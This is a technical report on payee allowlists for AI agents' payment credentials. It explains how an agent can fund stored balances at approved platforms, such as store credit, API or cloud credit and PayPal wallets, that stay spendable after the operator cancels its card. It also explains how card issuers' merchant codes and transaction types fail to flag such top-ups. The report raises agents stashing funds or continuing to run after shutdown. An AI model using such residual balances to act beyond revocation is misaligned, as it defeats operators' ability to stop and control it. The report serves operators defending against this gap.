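# Stored balances at approved platforms: a gap in payee allowlists for AI agents

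## Payee allowlists, agent payment credentials and stored balances

A payee allowlist restricts a payment credential to named recipients. Businesses and private users have started to give payment credentials to AI agents, which are language-model programs that can browse websites, fill in forms and place orders on their own. An allowlist limits the loss if the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it. The operator (the person or organisation that gives the agent its authority and can withdraw it) lists the suppliers the agent needs, and payments to anyone else fail.

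Some of those suppliers are platforms, which here means approved payees that keep customer accounts, such as marketplaces, app stores, digital wallets and cloud providers. Many platforms let customers store money in their accounts. An agent that adds money to such an account has paid an approved payee and broken no rule, but the money may remain usable after the operator cancels the agent's card.

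### How an agent gets money to spend

An agent pays a seller with a payment credential, which is a card, token or signed mandate that draws on the operator's money. *Issuing for agents*, a developer guide from the payments company Stripe, describes several forms of credential, all of which start from a card that Stripe issues. The agent can type the details of a virtual card into an ordinary web checkout. If the seller supports it, the agent can instead present a Shared Payment Token, which Stripe derives from the card and limits to that seller, or a token that Visa or Mastercard creates from the card for use by agents.

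A business can give each agent its own virtual card with its own limits. It can also label the card with details such as the agent's identifier and an order number, so that it can trace a charge to the task behind it. Stripe also lets operators with the right permissions ask an agent to create cards. This gives the agent more power than holding one card does, because cancelling that card does not remove the agent's ability to create others.

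Consumer wallets usually give the agent a substitute credential that charges the user's existing card or bank account. A few newer products give the agent its own account.

### One card payment, from checkout to decision

Suppose an agent that restocks a small company's warehouse wants to buy $99 of equipment from Acme Supplies, the merchant in Stripe's sample data. The agent fills a basket and enters the card number. Acme's payment processor then sends an authorisation request, with the card details and the amount, over the card network to the issuer, the institution that issues the card and approves or declines each charge. No money has moved yet, and Acme waits for the issuer's answer before it confirms the order.

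Stripe lets the operator help decide that answer. Before the charge goes through, Stripe sends the operator's server the amount, the merchant's name, city and country, a four-digit merchant category code for the line of business, and the labels on the card. The operator's software then approves or declines the charge. If it doesn't respond in time (two seconds by default), Stripe applies the card's own default rules. The merchant receives the decision and either completes the sale or reports a declined card. Settlement usually follows a day or two later, and the final amount can differ from the authorised one. In one example from Stripe, the operator authorised $75 and the merchant collected $92.

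The operator's software applies the allowlist when a payment is being authorised. It checks that the merchant's name or category fits the agent's task, which Stripe calls a "business match". This check takes some care to write, because the card in the sample request is labelled "supplier_acme" while the merchant appears as "Acme Supplies", and the operator's code has to treat the two as the same firm.

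The card-level rules in Stripe's guide restrict categories and amounts, so an operator who keeps the list of approved names only on its own server seems to have no name check whenever that server misses the two-second limit. The operator should set the card's default rules with that case in mind.

The payee rule has no further effect once the issuer has approved the charge. The operator can still dispute the payment or freeze the card to block the next one, but the merchant was still an approved recipient when the agent paid.

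### How current systems express a payee limit

Stripe's card controls have two layers. The first is settings on the card itself. One of Stripe's examples limits a travel agent's card to the airline and hotel categories, and another caps a card at $1,000 a month and $100 per charge. A category is a looser limit than a payee, since a card open to airlines will pay any airline. The second layer is the live check described above, where an operator can require a particular name. Operators who want a true payee allowlist need this second layer, which they have to build and keep running themselves.

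Single-use cards restrict an agent's spending further. A user first grants the agent access to Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. The agent then files a spend request with some context about the purchase, and once the user approves it, Link returns a one-time card or a Shared Payment Token (Hill, *Giving agents the ability to pay*). Link can restrict that credential by amount, currency and merchant, and the agent never sees the user's real card details. *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* (Arvinte, 2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Stripe issues its single-use cards for the exact value of the purchase and then charges that amount to the customer's real card.

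A single-use card set to an exact amount is good protection against overcharging and against thieves who copy the number, but it does little about stored value. It can pay for a $50 gift card just as it can pay for a $50 pair of shoes. After the gift card purchase, the single-use card no longer works, but the $50 is still held in an account.

Merchant-locked cards restrict payees in a similar way without a list. Some virtual-card companies sell cards that lock to the first merchant that charges them and decline charges from any other. The company compares the merchant descriptor, the short text that identifies the seller on a statement, with the descriptor from the first charge. It allows some variation because a large marketplace may use more than one descriptor. If an agent makes the first purchase, the agent chooses the payee, so an operator would do better to make that purchase personally.

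The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases by agents, applies the test earlier. It expresses a user's authority as a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two modes. If the user is present, they see and approve the finished checkout. If not, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, which contains constraints and the agent's public key. The agent later assembles a purchase and signs a "closed" mandate for it, naming the payee, the amount and the payment instrument.

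Under AP2, the closed mandate goes to the credential provider and, in some cases, the card network. They must check it against every constraint before they release a payment credential, so an agent that names a disallowed payee does not receive one. With an ordinary card, the agent already holds the number, and the issuer declines a disallowed payee at authorisation.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the payee limit as a constraint called `payment.allowed_payees`, which holds an array of merchants identified, for example, by name and website. To satisfy the constraint, the payee in the closed mandate must be in the array.

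Other constraints set a range for the amount, limit how often the agent can reuse the mandate, or impose a total budget. For a budget *B*, a payment of amount *a* passes only if *a* + *S* ≤ *B*, where *S* is the sum of the payments already made under the mandate. In AP2's worked example, the user allows one merchant and at most $200, and the mandate expires after an hour. The agent closes the mandate with a payment of $199 thirteen seconds after it is created.

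None of these payment constraints depends on what the $199 buys. (AP2 also has the merchant sign the contents of the checkout, under a separate mandate.) The budget rule is further limited because it counts money when it leaves the operator. Buying $199 of store credit therefore uses $199 of the budget on the day of the payment, and the agent's later purchases with that credit are not counted.

### How much a person still approves

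A payee rule matters most when no person reviews the purchase, and products launched in November 2026 differ a good deal in how much human review they involve.

ChatGPT Wallet is one of the more cautious payment systems for agents. OpenAI launched it on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, and the wallet is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. Users must also be 18 or over and hold an eligible card from a US issuer, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026).

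The user adds a card once. When the agent is ready to buy, the wallet displays the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and the user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the merchant charges like any other card. The wallet keeps a record of what the user allowed. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* notes that banks and networks still evaluate each transaction, so the user's approval does not replace the issuer's decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* states that the user must authorise each purchase individually in the initial release.

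This is a real safeguard for stored balances because the user sees the items as well as the payee, so a gift card in the basket should be visible as a gift card. Its effectiveness depends on how closely users read approval screens when they see many in a day. A user who approves a gift card or a deposit also approves the stored balance it creates.

OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set parameters instead of approving each one. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) gives spending limits, categories and time periods as examples. The parameters may also include approved merchants. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, Fortune (2026) reported that Visa promised spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants for shopping. Hill writes that Stripe also plans to let Link users set spending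 limits and choose when an agent can act without further approval.

Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that, in one use the companies have in mind, OpenAI's Codex coding agents could eventually buy extra model usage, access to software interfaces and other services on their own, within limits set by the user. Providers often sell such services as prepaid credit, so an agent making an ordinary purchase would often leave a stored balance with the payee.

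Navoka, an AI payment agent that the payments company Wirex (2026) announced on 12 November, already works largely without human involvement. The Paypers describes an agent with its own IBAN (international bank account number), debit card and wallets for two stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to the dollar and the euro. These are separate from the user's personal accounts. The user sets allowed merchants, spending limits, daily caps and a list of countries, and Wirex checks each card payment against these rules. The agent cannot change them. Only transactions that fall outside the rules wait for the user's approval, so a payment to an allowed merchant within the limits goes through without anyone reviewing what the agent is buying.

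Navoka also has a kill switch that lets the user freeze the card, pause the rules and disconnect any AI assistants linked to the service. The card, the rules and those connections are under Wirex's control, but an account that the agent has opened at an allowed merchant is not, and nothing in the description of the switch suggests that it affects such accounts. As of mid-November 2026 Navoka was open by invitation only, so few people can have tested this.

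Some platforms block agents entirely, so the question does not arise there for now. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Among banks, JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that try to pay with card details supplied by the customer, according to Arvinte. Walmart, by contrast, lets customers authorise agents. An operator therefore has to check each platform on the list separately and recheck it periodically, because these policies are changing from month to month.

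### Stored balances and the two credentials

A stored balance is value that a platform records in an account and accepts for later use. Examples include gift-card funds, store credit, prepaid credits and a seller's proceeds. A top-up is a payment that adds to a stored balance instead of buying goods or services immediately.

OpenAI's own products include a stored balance. OpenAI's *Using your ChatGPT balance* describes an account balance in US dollars that a customer can put toward eligible purchases on the ChatGPT website. It can include redeemed gift cards and other credits, such as billing adjustments. Adding funds does not by itself buy a subscription or anything else; the money stays in the account until the customer uses it. ChatGPT Wallet is a separate product that passes a charge through to the user's card and, as OpenAI describes it, holds no money of its own. The names are easy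 to confuse, and OpenAI's help page on gift cards even refers to the account balance as a "wallet balance".

Prepaid service credits are another form of stored balance. Under OpenAI's terms, unused credits expire a year after purchase, OpenAI refunds them only where the law requires it, and customers may not transfer or sell them. OpenAI also states in the terms that the balance is not a bank account, a wallet or any kind of stored-value account. That may matter to a regulator, but for an operator who wants to know what an agent can still consume, the credits are a stored balance because somebody paid for them earlier and the account holder can draw on them later.

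To use a stored balance, an agent needs a platform credential, which is a login, session, API key (a secret code that identifies software to a service) or delegated access to the account that holds the balance. Different parties issue the payment credential and the platform credential, and cancelling one generally doesn't cancel the other. A card issuer can cancel a card within seconds, for example, but the shop must separately revoke the agent's password or session.

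In ordinary billing, an account is already separate from the card that funds it. OpenAI's *Removing a payment method* warns customers that taking a card off an account does not cancel a subscription, erase past invoices or reverse charges. The account stays open and keeps whatever it has already received.

### The gap

An allowlist restricts who may receive a payment, and the issuer or credential provider applies it when the agent pays. It does not limit how long the recipient keeps the value or what the recipient later supplies in return. If the recipient is a platform that accepts stored value, one approved payment can therefore fund later purchases. No payee check applies to those purchases because they involve no new payment from the operator.

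An agent pays $50 into its account at an approved store, and the next day the operator cancels the agent's card. The store account still holds the $50, which the agent can spend if it is still logged in.

The gap exists only if the payee keeps a customer balance, the agent still has a working platform credential, and the platform lets that credential spend the balance. It does not arise with a supplier that ships goods against an invoice and keeps no such balance. An agent can build up a balance without malice, by buying prepaid credit because a cloud provider requires it or by accepting store credit for a returned item, and the result is the same as if it had deliberately put money aside.

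The consequences are most serious at shutdown. The obvious step for an operator who sees an agent behaving oddly is revocation, which means cancelling the agent's card or other credential so that it authorises nothing further. The issuer then declines every later charge, and the operator may believe that the agent can no longer spend. But the agent may still have a residual balance, which is stored value it can use after revocation. The issuer can't block purchases from this balance, and the card's records show neither an approval nor a decline for them.

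## What the card issuer sees when an agent pays a platform

To keep an agent's money out of stored balances, an issuer would need to know who finally receives the money from each charge and whether it buys goods or stored value, but the issuer sees only a short authorisation message. The card networks decide what sellers must put in that message, and under Visa's rules, what the issuer can learn from it depends heavily on the platform's type of business. Some top-ups are clearly labelled, but others look exactly like a purchase of goods.

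### The fields in a charge

The card issuer relies on the seller's name, location and merchant category code (MCC) in the payment message. The acquirer, which is the institution that signs the seller up to accept cards, assigns these details. Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) sets the rules for them.

The name field holds 25 characters. Sellers must abbreviate longer names, but not the part that identifies the seller. In Visa's example, New York Home Hardware Distributors could appear as "N Y HOME HARDWARE DISTR." or "NEW YORK HOME HDW DISTR." If an operator copies a supplier's name from its letterhead, the allowlist may therefore decline the supplier's charges. Copying the name from an earlier card statement is safer.

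For online purchases, the kind agents usually make, Visa requires the merchant's city field to contain a customer-service telephone number, a web address or an email address instead of a city. The operator can use this as a second item to compare with the allowlist, although the field has room for only 13 characters.

The MCC describes the seller's main line of business, measured by annual sales. One of Visa's examples is a shop that sells books, stationery and newspapers and has a music department. Books make up most of its sales, so the shop uses the bookshop code, 5942. If an agent buys a CD there, the issuer sees a purchase from a bookshop. A seller may use a separate code for each line of business but usually doesn't have to.

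Visa makes exceptions for certain transactions. A shop that sells what Visa calls quasi-cash must put those sales under code 6051 or 6012, even if they are a sideline. The title of 6051 covers foreign currency, money orders, traveller's cheques and cryptocurrency, among other things. Cryptocurrency purchases must also carry special indicators in the authorisation request. An issuer can recognise these sales quite reliably because the code describes the transaction rather than the shop.

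### Merchant, payment facilitator or marketplace

Visa's distinction between merchants, payment facilitators and marketplaces largely determines whether the issuer can tell who receives the money.

A merchant sells under its own name. Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024), a guide to the companies between sellers and acquirers, lists several tests for identifying the merchant: whose brand the customer believes they are buying from, who owns or holds the goods, who books the sale as revenue, and who handles returns. The data manual applies similar tests to DJS, a department store that leases counters to perfume companies that own their stock. Customers can pay at any till and DJS handles their disputes, so DJS is the merchant for the perfume as well. Some of the money presumably goes to the perfume company, but the charge appears under DJS's name.

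A payment facilitator signs up sellers on an acquirer's behalf, collects their card takings and passes them on, or does both. Each seller remains the merchant for its own sales. Visa requires the facilitator to assess each seller's business and assign the code that fits it, so a florist and a dentist who use the same facilitator appear under different codes.

A facilitator's charge can show either the seller's name alone or the facilitator's name, an asterisk and then the seller's name. The data manual tells facilitators to choose whichever form the cardholder will recognise more easily. Visa's earlier guide gives only the combined form, so an operator should expect to see both. Both forms include the seller's name, so the issuer can normally tell whom the agent is paying.

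A marketplace brings many sellers together on one website or app under its own brand and takes payments for them. Visa's *Payment Facilitator and Marketplace Risk Guide* (2021) describes the marketplace as the "merchant of record", which holds the contract with the acquirer and whose name appears on the customer's receipt. On the charge, the marketplace may show only its own name, or it may add an asterisk and the retailer's name.

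The data manual illustrates this with Corriedale's, a fictitious marketplace for sheep farmers with several hundred sellers. Customers can see which retailer offers each item and can pay several retailers in one transaction. If an agent did this, the issuer would see one charge from Corriedale's. An operator who adds Corriedale's to an allowlist therefore approves all of its sellers, including any who join later.

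The location and the category code don't help much either. Visa requires a marketplace to process each sale under the marketplace's own location, even if the retailer is in another country. A country limit like Navoka's would therefore check where the marketplace is based. A marketplace with a single line of business, such as food delivery, uses the code for that line. One that sells many kinds of goods can use code 5262, "Marketplaces".

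According to *Beyond the Acquirer*, Visa bars travel agents and certain high-risk sellers from selling through a marketplace, and limits how much of the marketplace's volume can come from any one foreign seller. These restrictions protect the card network but do little for an operator who wants an agent to buy from only one retailer. If the marketplace prints retailer names, the operator can require a particular one, but this rule will start declining good purchases if the marketplace stops printing them.

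Some websites look like marketplaces but don't count as marketplaces under Visa's rules. Specialist Parts of Munich, another of the manual's fictitious companies, brings together buyers and sellers of vintage car parts but leaves the sellers to arrange their own payments. Charges would come from the sellers or their facilitators, so an allowlist entry for the website would probably match none of them. The operator would have to list each seller separately, which is more work but produces a much tighter rule.

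The same company can also fall into more than one of these classes, because Visa classifies each transaction separately. A platform that sells its own products alongside those of other retailers may be a merchant for one sale and a marketplace for the next, so its charges may not all have the same format.

### Why a facilitator's prefix is too broad

Suppose Acme Supplies accepts cards through a fictional facilitator called QuickPay. Its charges appear as `QuickPay*Acme Supplies`. The second half is sometimes abbreviated, so to avoid false declines, the operator writes a rule that approves any name starting with `QuickPay*`.

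That rule approves every seller whose charges carry QuickPay's name. The prefix identifies the payment processor, so it is the same for a hardware supplier, a nail salon and a shop that sells gift cards. QuickPay decides which sellers the allowlist's single entry covers, and the operator will not hear about new ones.

Those sellers could include a wallet. Visa permits payment facilitators to serve wallets that hold stored value (*Digital Wallets in Visa's Ecosystem*, 2024), so a prefix rule could let the agent load a balance that it can spend at many other shops.

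The operator should match the seller's name instead and accept it with or without the facilitator's name in front. To find the seller's name, the software has to know beforehand which names belong to facilitators, because the payee can be on either side of the asterisk. The payee is on the right in `QuickPay*Acme` but on the left in `Acme*10482`, because Visa also lets an ordinary merchant put an order number after the asterisk. The same applies to merchant-locked cards, which compare descriptors in a similar way.

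Visa also requires identifiers, which are more precise than names. *Beyond the Acquirer* lists one for the facilitator and another for the seller behind it, both sent with the transaction. An issuer could match on the seller's identifier and avoid the problem of abbreviated names. However, Stripe's guide for operators describes only the merchant's name, place and category, so an operator would need to ask its issuer whether the identifiers are available. For marketplaces, Visa's comparison mentions no separate identifier for the retailer.

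### Visa's wallet classes

An issuer can know exactly whom the agent paid without knowing whether the charge bought goods or stored value. Visa handles this distinction mainly through its rules for digital wallets. It sorts wallets by whether they hold money and whether they can draw on the customer's card during a purchase.

A pass-through wallet, such as ChatGPT Wallet, holds no money and passes the customer's card details to the seller, who charges the card as usual. A stored-value wallet gives the customer an account, which they must load with money before buying anything.

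A staged wallet can also hold loaded money, but it can charge the card at the moment of purchase if the balance is too low. Visa calls this back-to-back funding. A wallet that can do this for even a small share of its purchases counts as staged.

Visa treats single-merchant wallets differently from all of these. If the stored money can be spent only within one brand and under one MCC, the merchant processes top-ups as ordinary purchases.

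| Charge on the customer's card | Transaction type | MCC | Name shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase through a pass-through wallet | Purchase | Seller's | Seller |
| Top-up of a single-brand, single-MCC merchant wallet | Purchase | Merchant's own | Merchant |
| Top-up of a stored-value wallet | Account Funding Transaction | 6540, 4829 or 6012 | Wallet operator |
| Top-up of a staged wallet in advance | Account Funding Transaction | 6051 | Wallet operator |
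| Purchase that a staged wallet funds on the spot | Purchase | Seller's | `Wallet operator*Seller` |

The choice among the three stored-value codes depends on what customers mostly do with the wallet. The code is 6540 if they mainly spend the balance at a network of retailers and 4829 if they mainly send money to each other. Eligible financial institutions can use 6012.

An Account Funding Transaction is the clearest sign of stored value that an issuer can receive. Visa (2025) explains in its brand standards for the Visa Direct payment service that this transaction works much like a payment, but moves money from one account to another instead of to a merchant and is not meant for buying goods or services. If a business uses the transaction on its own, the account that receives the money must belong to the cardholder. Under this rule, an agent using a company's card should load only a wallet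 account that belongs to the company.

These transactions can carry more detail than a purchase. Engler's *6540*, a help page from the payment processor NomuPay, lists the information merchants must submit, including the sender's name and address, the recipient's name and a two-letter code for the transaction's purpose. TU means a top-up of a prepaid card or account, and FT means a general transfer of funds. Visa's wallet guide gives FT for stored-value wallets and WT for staged wallets. An issuer that looked for only one of these codes would miss some of the loads.

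Some loads may also not arrive in this form yet. Engler writes that the requirement depends on the merchant's use case and its acquirer, and that timetables differ between acquirers. A wallet whose acquirer hasn't made the change may still send its top-ups as purchases, and the MCC would then be the issuer's only clue that the payment is a load.

The MCC alone is a weaker clue than the transaction type. Besides staged-wallet loads, 6051 covers foreign currency and debt repayment, and 6012 is also used for merchandise and services from financial institutions. The code can also change. If a stored-value wallet adds back-to-back funding, Visa reclassifies it as staged, and its advance top-ups move from 6540 to 6051. A rule that blocks only 6540 then misses those top-ups, even though the customer's balance is no different.

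High-risk sellers are an exception to the codes in the table. If a wallet lets customers pay gambling sites, for example, Visa requires the wallet either to keep money for those sites in a separate purse or to code every transaction as high-risk. Top-ups of the separate purse carry the high-risk seller's MCC, and money in the general purse may never go to those sellers. The issuer can therefore tell from a top-up's code whether the agent may later spend the balance at high-risk sellers.

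### One wallet, two kinds of charge

Staged wallets cause a problem for allowlists because the card issuer sees the same wallet under two different names. For an advance top-up, the issuer sees only the wallet operator's name. For a purchase that the wallet funds at the time of sale, it sees the operator's name, an asterisk and the seller's name.

Suppose an operator approves a staged wallet called NewWallet. If the rule requires an exact match with `NewWallet`, it approves advance top-ups and declines purchases that name a seller. The operator would want nearly the opposite, because top-ups create stored value, while purchases that name a seller show where the money goes. If the rule accepts anything that starts with `NewWallet`, it approves top-ups and purchases from every seller that accepts the wallet.

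A better rule would check the transaction type first, block Account Funding Transactions from the wallet, and approve purchases only if the name after the asterisk is on the allowlist. The issuer would have to either show the operator the transaction type or apply the rule itself.

When the agent spends money already loaded into the wallet, connected sellers accept the payment through the wallet's own brand, and Visa notes that they aren't accepting a Visa card. Some stored-value wallets also give the customer a prepaid Visa card that spends the balance. Purchases with that card cross Visa's network as charges on the prepaid card, so the issuer of the original card isn't asked to approve them.

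Visa forbids wallets from combining a card of this kind with back-to-back funding, a practice it calls card fronting. If the prepaid card holds too little money, the wallet must not pull the difference from another card to complete the same transaction. Visa allows a prepaid card that already has enough money loaded.

### Wallets that work at one merchant

The merchant wallet is probably the most important class for ordinary suppliers, because store credit and prepaid accounts often work only with the company that sold them. An agent might load $200 into its account at a hardware shop or buy $200 worth of tools there. Under Visa's rules for single-brand wallets, both transactions appear as purchases with the shop's code and name, so no rule based on those fields can tell them apart.

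Different rules apply if the wallet works across several brands. Ruggles (2023) explained them to merchants that use the payment processor Checkout.com in *Clarifying Visa's merchant wallet definitions and rules*, and Visa's 2024 guide keeps the same scheme. If all the brands belong to one company and share an MCC, advance top-ups are still purchases. If such a wallet also offers back-to-back funding, it becomes a staged wallet, and the processor has to register it and send top-ups as Account Funding Transactions. If the brands have different MCCs, the wallet is either a stored-value or a staged wallet, and its top-ups are Account Funding Transactions either way.

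A card issuer can't conclude from the label "purchase" that an agent bought any goods. For example, one company might own two clothing brands with the same merchant category code, while another owns a clothing brand and a restaurant chain. If each sells $50 of prepaid credit, the issuer sees the first company's top-up as a clothing purchase and the second's as account funding, although both companies sold stored value.

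Prepaid credit with a cloud or AI provider seems to belong with the single-merchant wallets if customers can spend it only on that provider's services and the provider uses one code. Visa's guide doesn't discuss this credit by name, so this is an inference from the general rule. If the inference is right, a $500 payment for API credits looks the same to the issuer as a $500 payment for last month's usage. An operator can tell them apart only from the provider's invoice or account page.

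A balance at a marketplace is harder to classify. It looks like a stored-value wallet that works at many sellers, because the retailers are separate businesses. But the marketplace is the merchant of record for every sale, and the money may be usable only on its website. *Beyond the Acquirer* excludes a wallet from the digital-wallet rules if its funds can't leave "the single merchant's environment", and a marketplace could argue that its wallet meets this condition. The operator can find out how a particular marketplace codes the charge by making a small test top-up.

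### A $100 purchase against a $25 balance

Back-to-back funding also makes the amount of a charge harder to interpret. Visa's guide gives the example of a customer who has $25 in a staged wallet and tries to buy something for $100. The wallet can collect the money from the card in three ways. The last column below follows by arithmetic.

| What the wallet collects | Charges on the card | Left in the wallet afterwards |
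|---|---|---|
| The full price, ignoring the balance | One charge of $100 | $25 |
| The difference between price and balance | One charge of $75 | $0 |
| Preset amounts of $25 | Three charges of $25 | $0 |

All of these charges should reach the issuer as purchases, with the seller's MCC and both names. In this respect, back-to-back funding is better for the operator than an advance top-up, because the issuer can check the seller before the agent gets the goods.

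But the amount is reliable only in the first case. Suppose the operator has capped each charge at $80. The cap blocks the purchase if the wallet charges the card the full price of $100. It does not block the same purchase if the wallet charges $75, or $25 three times, because the cap applies only to card charges and the agent can cover the rest with $25 from an earlier payment.

The first case also leaves the old $25 in the wallet, even though the last charge on the card matched a real purchase exactly.

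Loading a wallet in preset amounts can leave new money in the account. Let *P* be the price, *B* the balance and *L* the preset amount. If the wallet keeps loading until it can cover the price, it needs *n* loads, where *n* is (*P* − *B*)/*L* rounded up to a whole number, and the purchase leaves a balance of *B* + *nL* − *P*. With a price of $90 instead of $100, the shortfall is $65, so the wallet still makes three loads of $25, and $10 stays in the account. Each load can appear on the card as a purchase from the seller, although $10 of the last one became stored value.

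Visa does not count a single automatic load of a fixed amount as back-to-back funding, even when a purchase triggers it, so the load goes through as a top-up. In one of Visa's examples, the wallet loads $50 whenever the balance falls to $10. If the balance already covers the purchase, the wallet does not need to charge the card.

### Gift cards from general retailers

An issuer can fairly easily recognise a business that mainly sells prepaid cards. The title of MCC 6540 on NomuPay's help page includes "Stored Value Card Purchase/Load", which covers buying such a card and adding money to one. Gift cards are harder to recognise if they come from a shop that mostly sells other things.

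Under the general rule in Visa's data manual, a merchant uses the code for its highest-selling line of business or gives each line its own code. The manual also lists transactions that must have a particular code regardless of the merchant's main business, such as fuel from automated pumps, cash from ATMs, quasi-cash and gambling. Gift cards do not appear by name in that list, so a department store would normally charge its own $50 gift card under 5311, the same code it uses for a coat.

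The rules for merchant wallets support the same conclusion. A gift card that works only at the store that sold it is a small prepaid balance with one merchant, and Ruggles gives a store card as an example of a merchant wallet. Visa has the merchant process money loaded into the wallet as a purchase if the wallet covers one brand and one MCC.

Neither argument settles every case. The acquirer and the merchant can agree on a second code for a separate line of business, and a large retailer might have one for prepaid cards. The code is also less clear when a supermarket sells other companies' gift cards. The money can then be spent elsewhere, so the reasoning about single-merchant wallets doesn't apply. The rule about the highest-selling line would still suggest the supermarket's own code, 5411, but 6540 would describe the sale better.

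An operator can check whether a retailer codes gift cards separately by buying a low-value one and looking at the code on the charge. The result holds only for that retailer and that way of buying, since the retailer's website and physical shops may have different codes. Even if the retailer codes gift cards separately, the issuer may receive a single request for $80 when the agent buys a $50 gift card and $30 of groceries together.

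### Mastercard's rules and newer editions

The names, codes and transaction types above are Visa's. Mastercard has its own rulebook, reissued in June (Mastercard, 2026). The manual for its payment switch has separate entries for sponsored merchants' names and payment facilitators' identification numbers, so Mastercard also has a place to record the seller behind a facilitator. But it may not format the names in the same way or sort wallets into the same classes. An operator whose agents use Mastercard cards should get the equivalent rules from the issuer before copying any of Visa's codes into an allowlist.

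Visa has also updated its data manual since April 2025. According to an unofficial web copy, the October 2025 edition (Visa, 2025) added codes for hotel brands and an airline and revised the descriptions for pharmacies and cash machines. It did not change the name formats for facilitators, marketplaces or staged wallets.

The October 2024 wallet guide seems to be the latest public edition. Visa offers it for information only, and the Visa Rules take precedence wherever the two conflict. Before relying on a code from the guide, an operator should make a small top-up at each approved platform and check what the issuer received.

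## Kinds of stored balance and what each can be used for

What an agent can do with $100 in its account at an approved platform depends on the kind of balance. If the $100 is prepaid credit with an AI company, the agent can run $100 worth of model calls. If it is in a digital wallet with payouts, the agent can spend it at many shops, send it to another person or move it to a bank account. The card issuer may have recorded either deposit as a $100 payment to an approved payee.

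Stored balances differ mostly because of the platform's terms, which determine what a balance can buy, whether it can move to another account, whether the platform pays it out, when it expires, and which identity checks or holds apply.

### Why the permitted uses matter more than the amount

The size of a stored balance limits how much the operator can lose. Its permitted uses determine who can end up with the money, how quickly it can leave and how hard it is to get back.

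An agent can spend API credit only on one company's services, and the balance falls only as fast as the agent uses them. If the operator cancels the agent's only API key while $60 is left, the $60 stays in the account.

An agent can send a wallet's entire balance in a single transfer. The recipient doesn't have to be on the operator's allowlist, because the allowlist applied only when the agent loaded the wallet. If the operator cancels the wallet login after the transfer, the recipient already has the money, and the operator needs the wallet company or the recipient to return it.

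The amount still matters, since $10,000 of API credit is a bigger potential loss than $5 in a wallet. But an operator might reasonably let an agent hold $500 of API credit and no wallet balance.

A balance with few uses can still be risky. A software agent can use model calls and servers directly, without a delivery address or a person's help. An operator who mainly worries that an agent will keep running after shutdown may care more about $100 of cloud credit than $100 of store credit, although the store credit buys a wider range of things. The order below ranks balances from narrowest to widest by how many goods they can buy and how many recipients they can pay. It is a good guide to financial loss but a poorer guide to what an agent could do with computing power.

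### Platform terms compared

The table below gives one example of each kind of balance. The advertising row comes from OpenAI's *Ad Credit Terms* and the API row from OpenAI's service credit terms. Apple's gift card terms also cover the balance in an Apple account, and Amazon's gift card terms also cover the balance held at its shop. The example for seller proceeds is a business account under PayPal's user agreement. PayPal is a payment company rather than a marketplace, but many sellers collect their takings there. The last row comes from PayPal's separate terms for personal Balance accounts.

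The Apple, Amazon and PayPal rows apply to the United States. A dash marks a point for which no term or date is cited.

| Balance | What it can buy | Transfer to another account | Payout | Expiry | Identity checks and holds | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional advertising credit (OpenAI) | OpenAI advertising, but not necessarily the taxes on it | No | No | 90 days after issue, unless the offer differs | OpenAI can suspend or revoke credit for fraud, misuse or non-payment | – |
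| Prepaid API credit (OpenAI) | Only the service for which OpenAI issued it | No | No, except where the law requires a refund | One year after purchase, unless OpenAI states otherwise at the sale | OpenAI can suspend or terminate the balance | 1 January 2026 |
| App-store balance (Apple) | Apps, digital content, services and Apple hardware | No | No, except where the law requires it | None stated | Apple can void the balance or suspend the account if it suspects fraud | 14 October 2024 |
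| Store balance (Amazon) | Eligible goods and services on Amazon's US site, including those of other sellers | No | No, except where the law requires it | None for gift cards issued after 1 October 2005 | Amazon can ask for proof of identity or ownership, or for another payment method | 7 March 2025 |
| Seller balance (PayPal business account) | Verified: goods and services. Unverified: only payments owed to PayPal | Verified: yes. Unverified: no | Yes, to a linked bank account or debit card, or by cheque | – | Business name, address and taxpayer number; PayPal can delay withdrawals | 29 June 2026 |
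| Wallet (PayPal Balance account) | Goods and services from any seller that takes PayPal or its debit card | Yes | Yes, to a linked bank account or debit card, by cheque or at a cash machine | – | Name, address, date of birth and taxpayer number; holds of up to 21 days, sometimes 180 | 19 February 2026 |

The largest difference in what a balance can be used for is between the Amazon row and the first PayPal row. Someone with access to any of the first four balances can only buy things with it, whereas someone with access to either of the two PayPal balances can move the money out of the account.

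The companies can also change these terms at short notice. If a change reduces a customer's rights, PayPal gives personal customers at least 21 days' notice but business customers only five. OpenAI's changes to its credit terms can take effect as soon as it posts them, and Amazon reserves the right to change its gift card terms without notice. An operator who read the terms when approving a platform may be relying on rules that no longer apply.

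### Advertising balances

Promotional credit is the narrowest balance in the table because it pays for only one service and expires soon. Under OpenAI's terms, the customer forfeits any credit left after 90 days and can't combine it with other discounts.

The credit may not cover every cost of a campaign. OpenAI can charge any remaining taxes to the customer's payment method, so an operator might see small charges from OpenAI on the agent's card while the credit pays for the advertisements. Those charges could help the operator notice that the agent is still running a campaign.

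An advertising balance that the customer has paid for may follow different rules from promotional credit. For example, the platform may let it last longer or refund it when the customer closes the account. An operator who approves an advertising platform should check the rules for each kind of balance separately.

The financial loss from an advertising balance is usually limited, but advertisements are public. If an agent keeps running a faulty campaign with leftover credit, the damage to the operator's reputation could easily cost more than the credit.

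### Prepaid API and cloud credits

Credit for one OpenAI service doesn't pay for another, so API credit has fewer uses than the ChatGPT balance described earlier. A company can therefore hold two balances with different uses for the same customer, and the operator needs to know which one the agent has filled.

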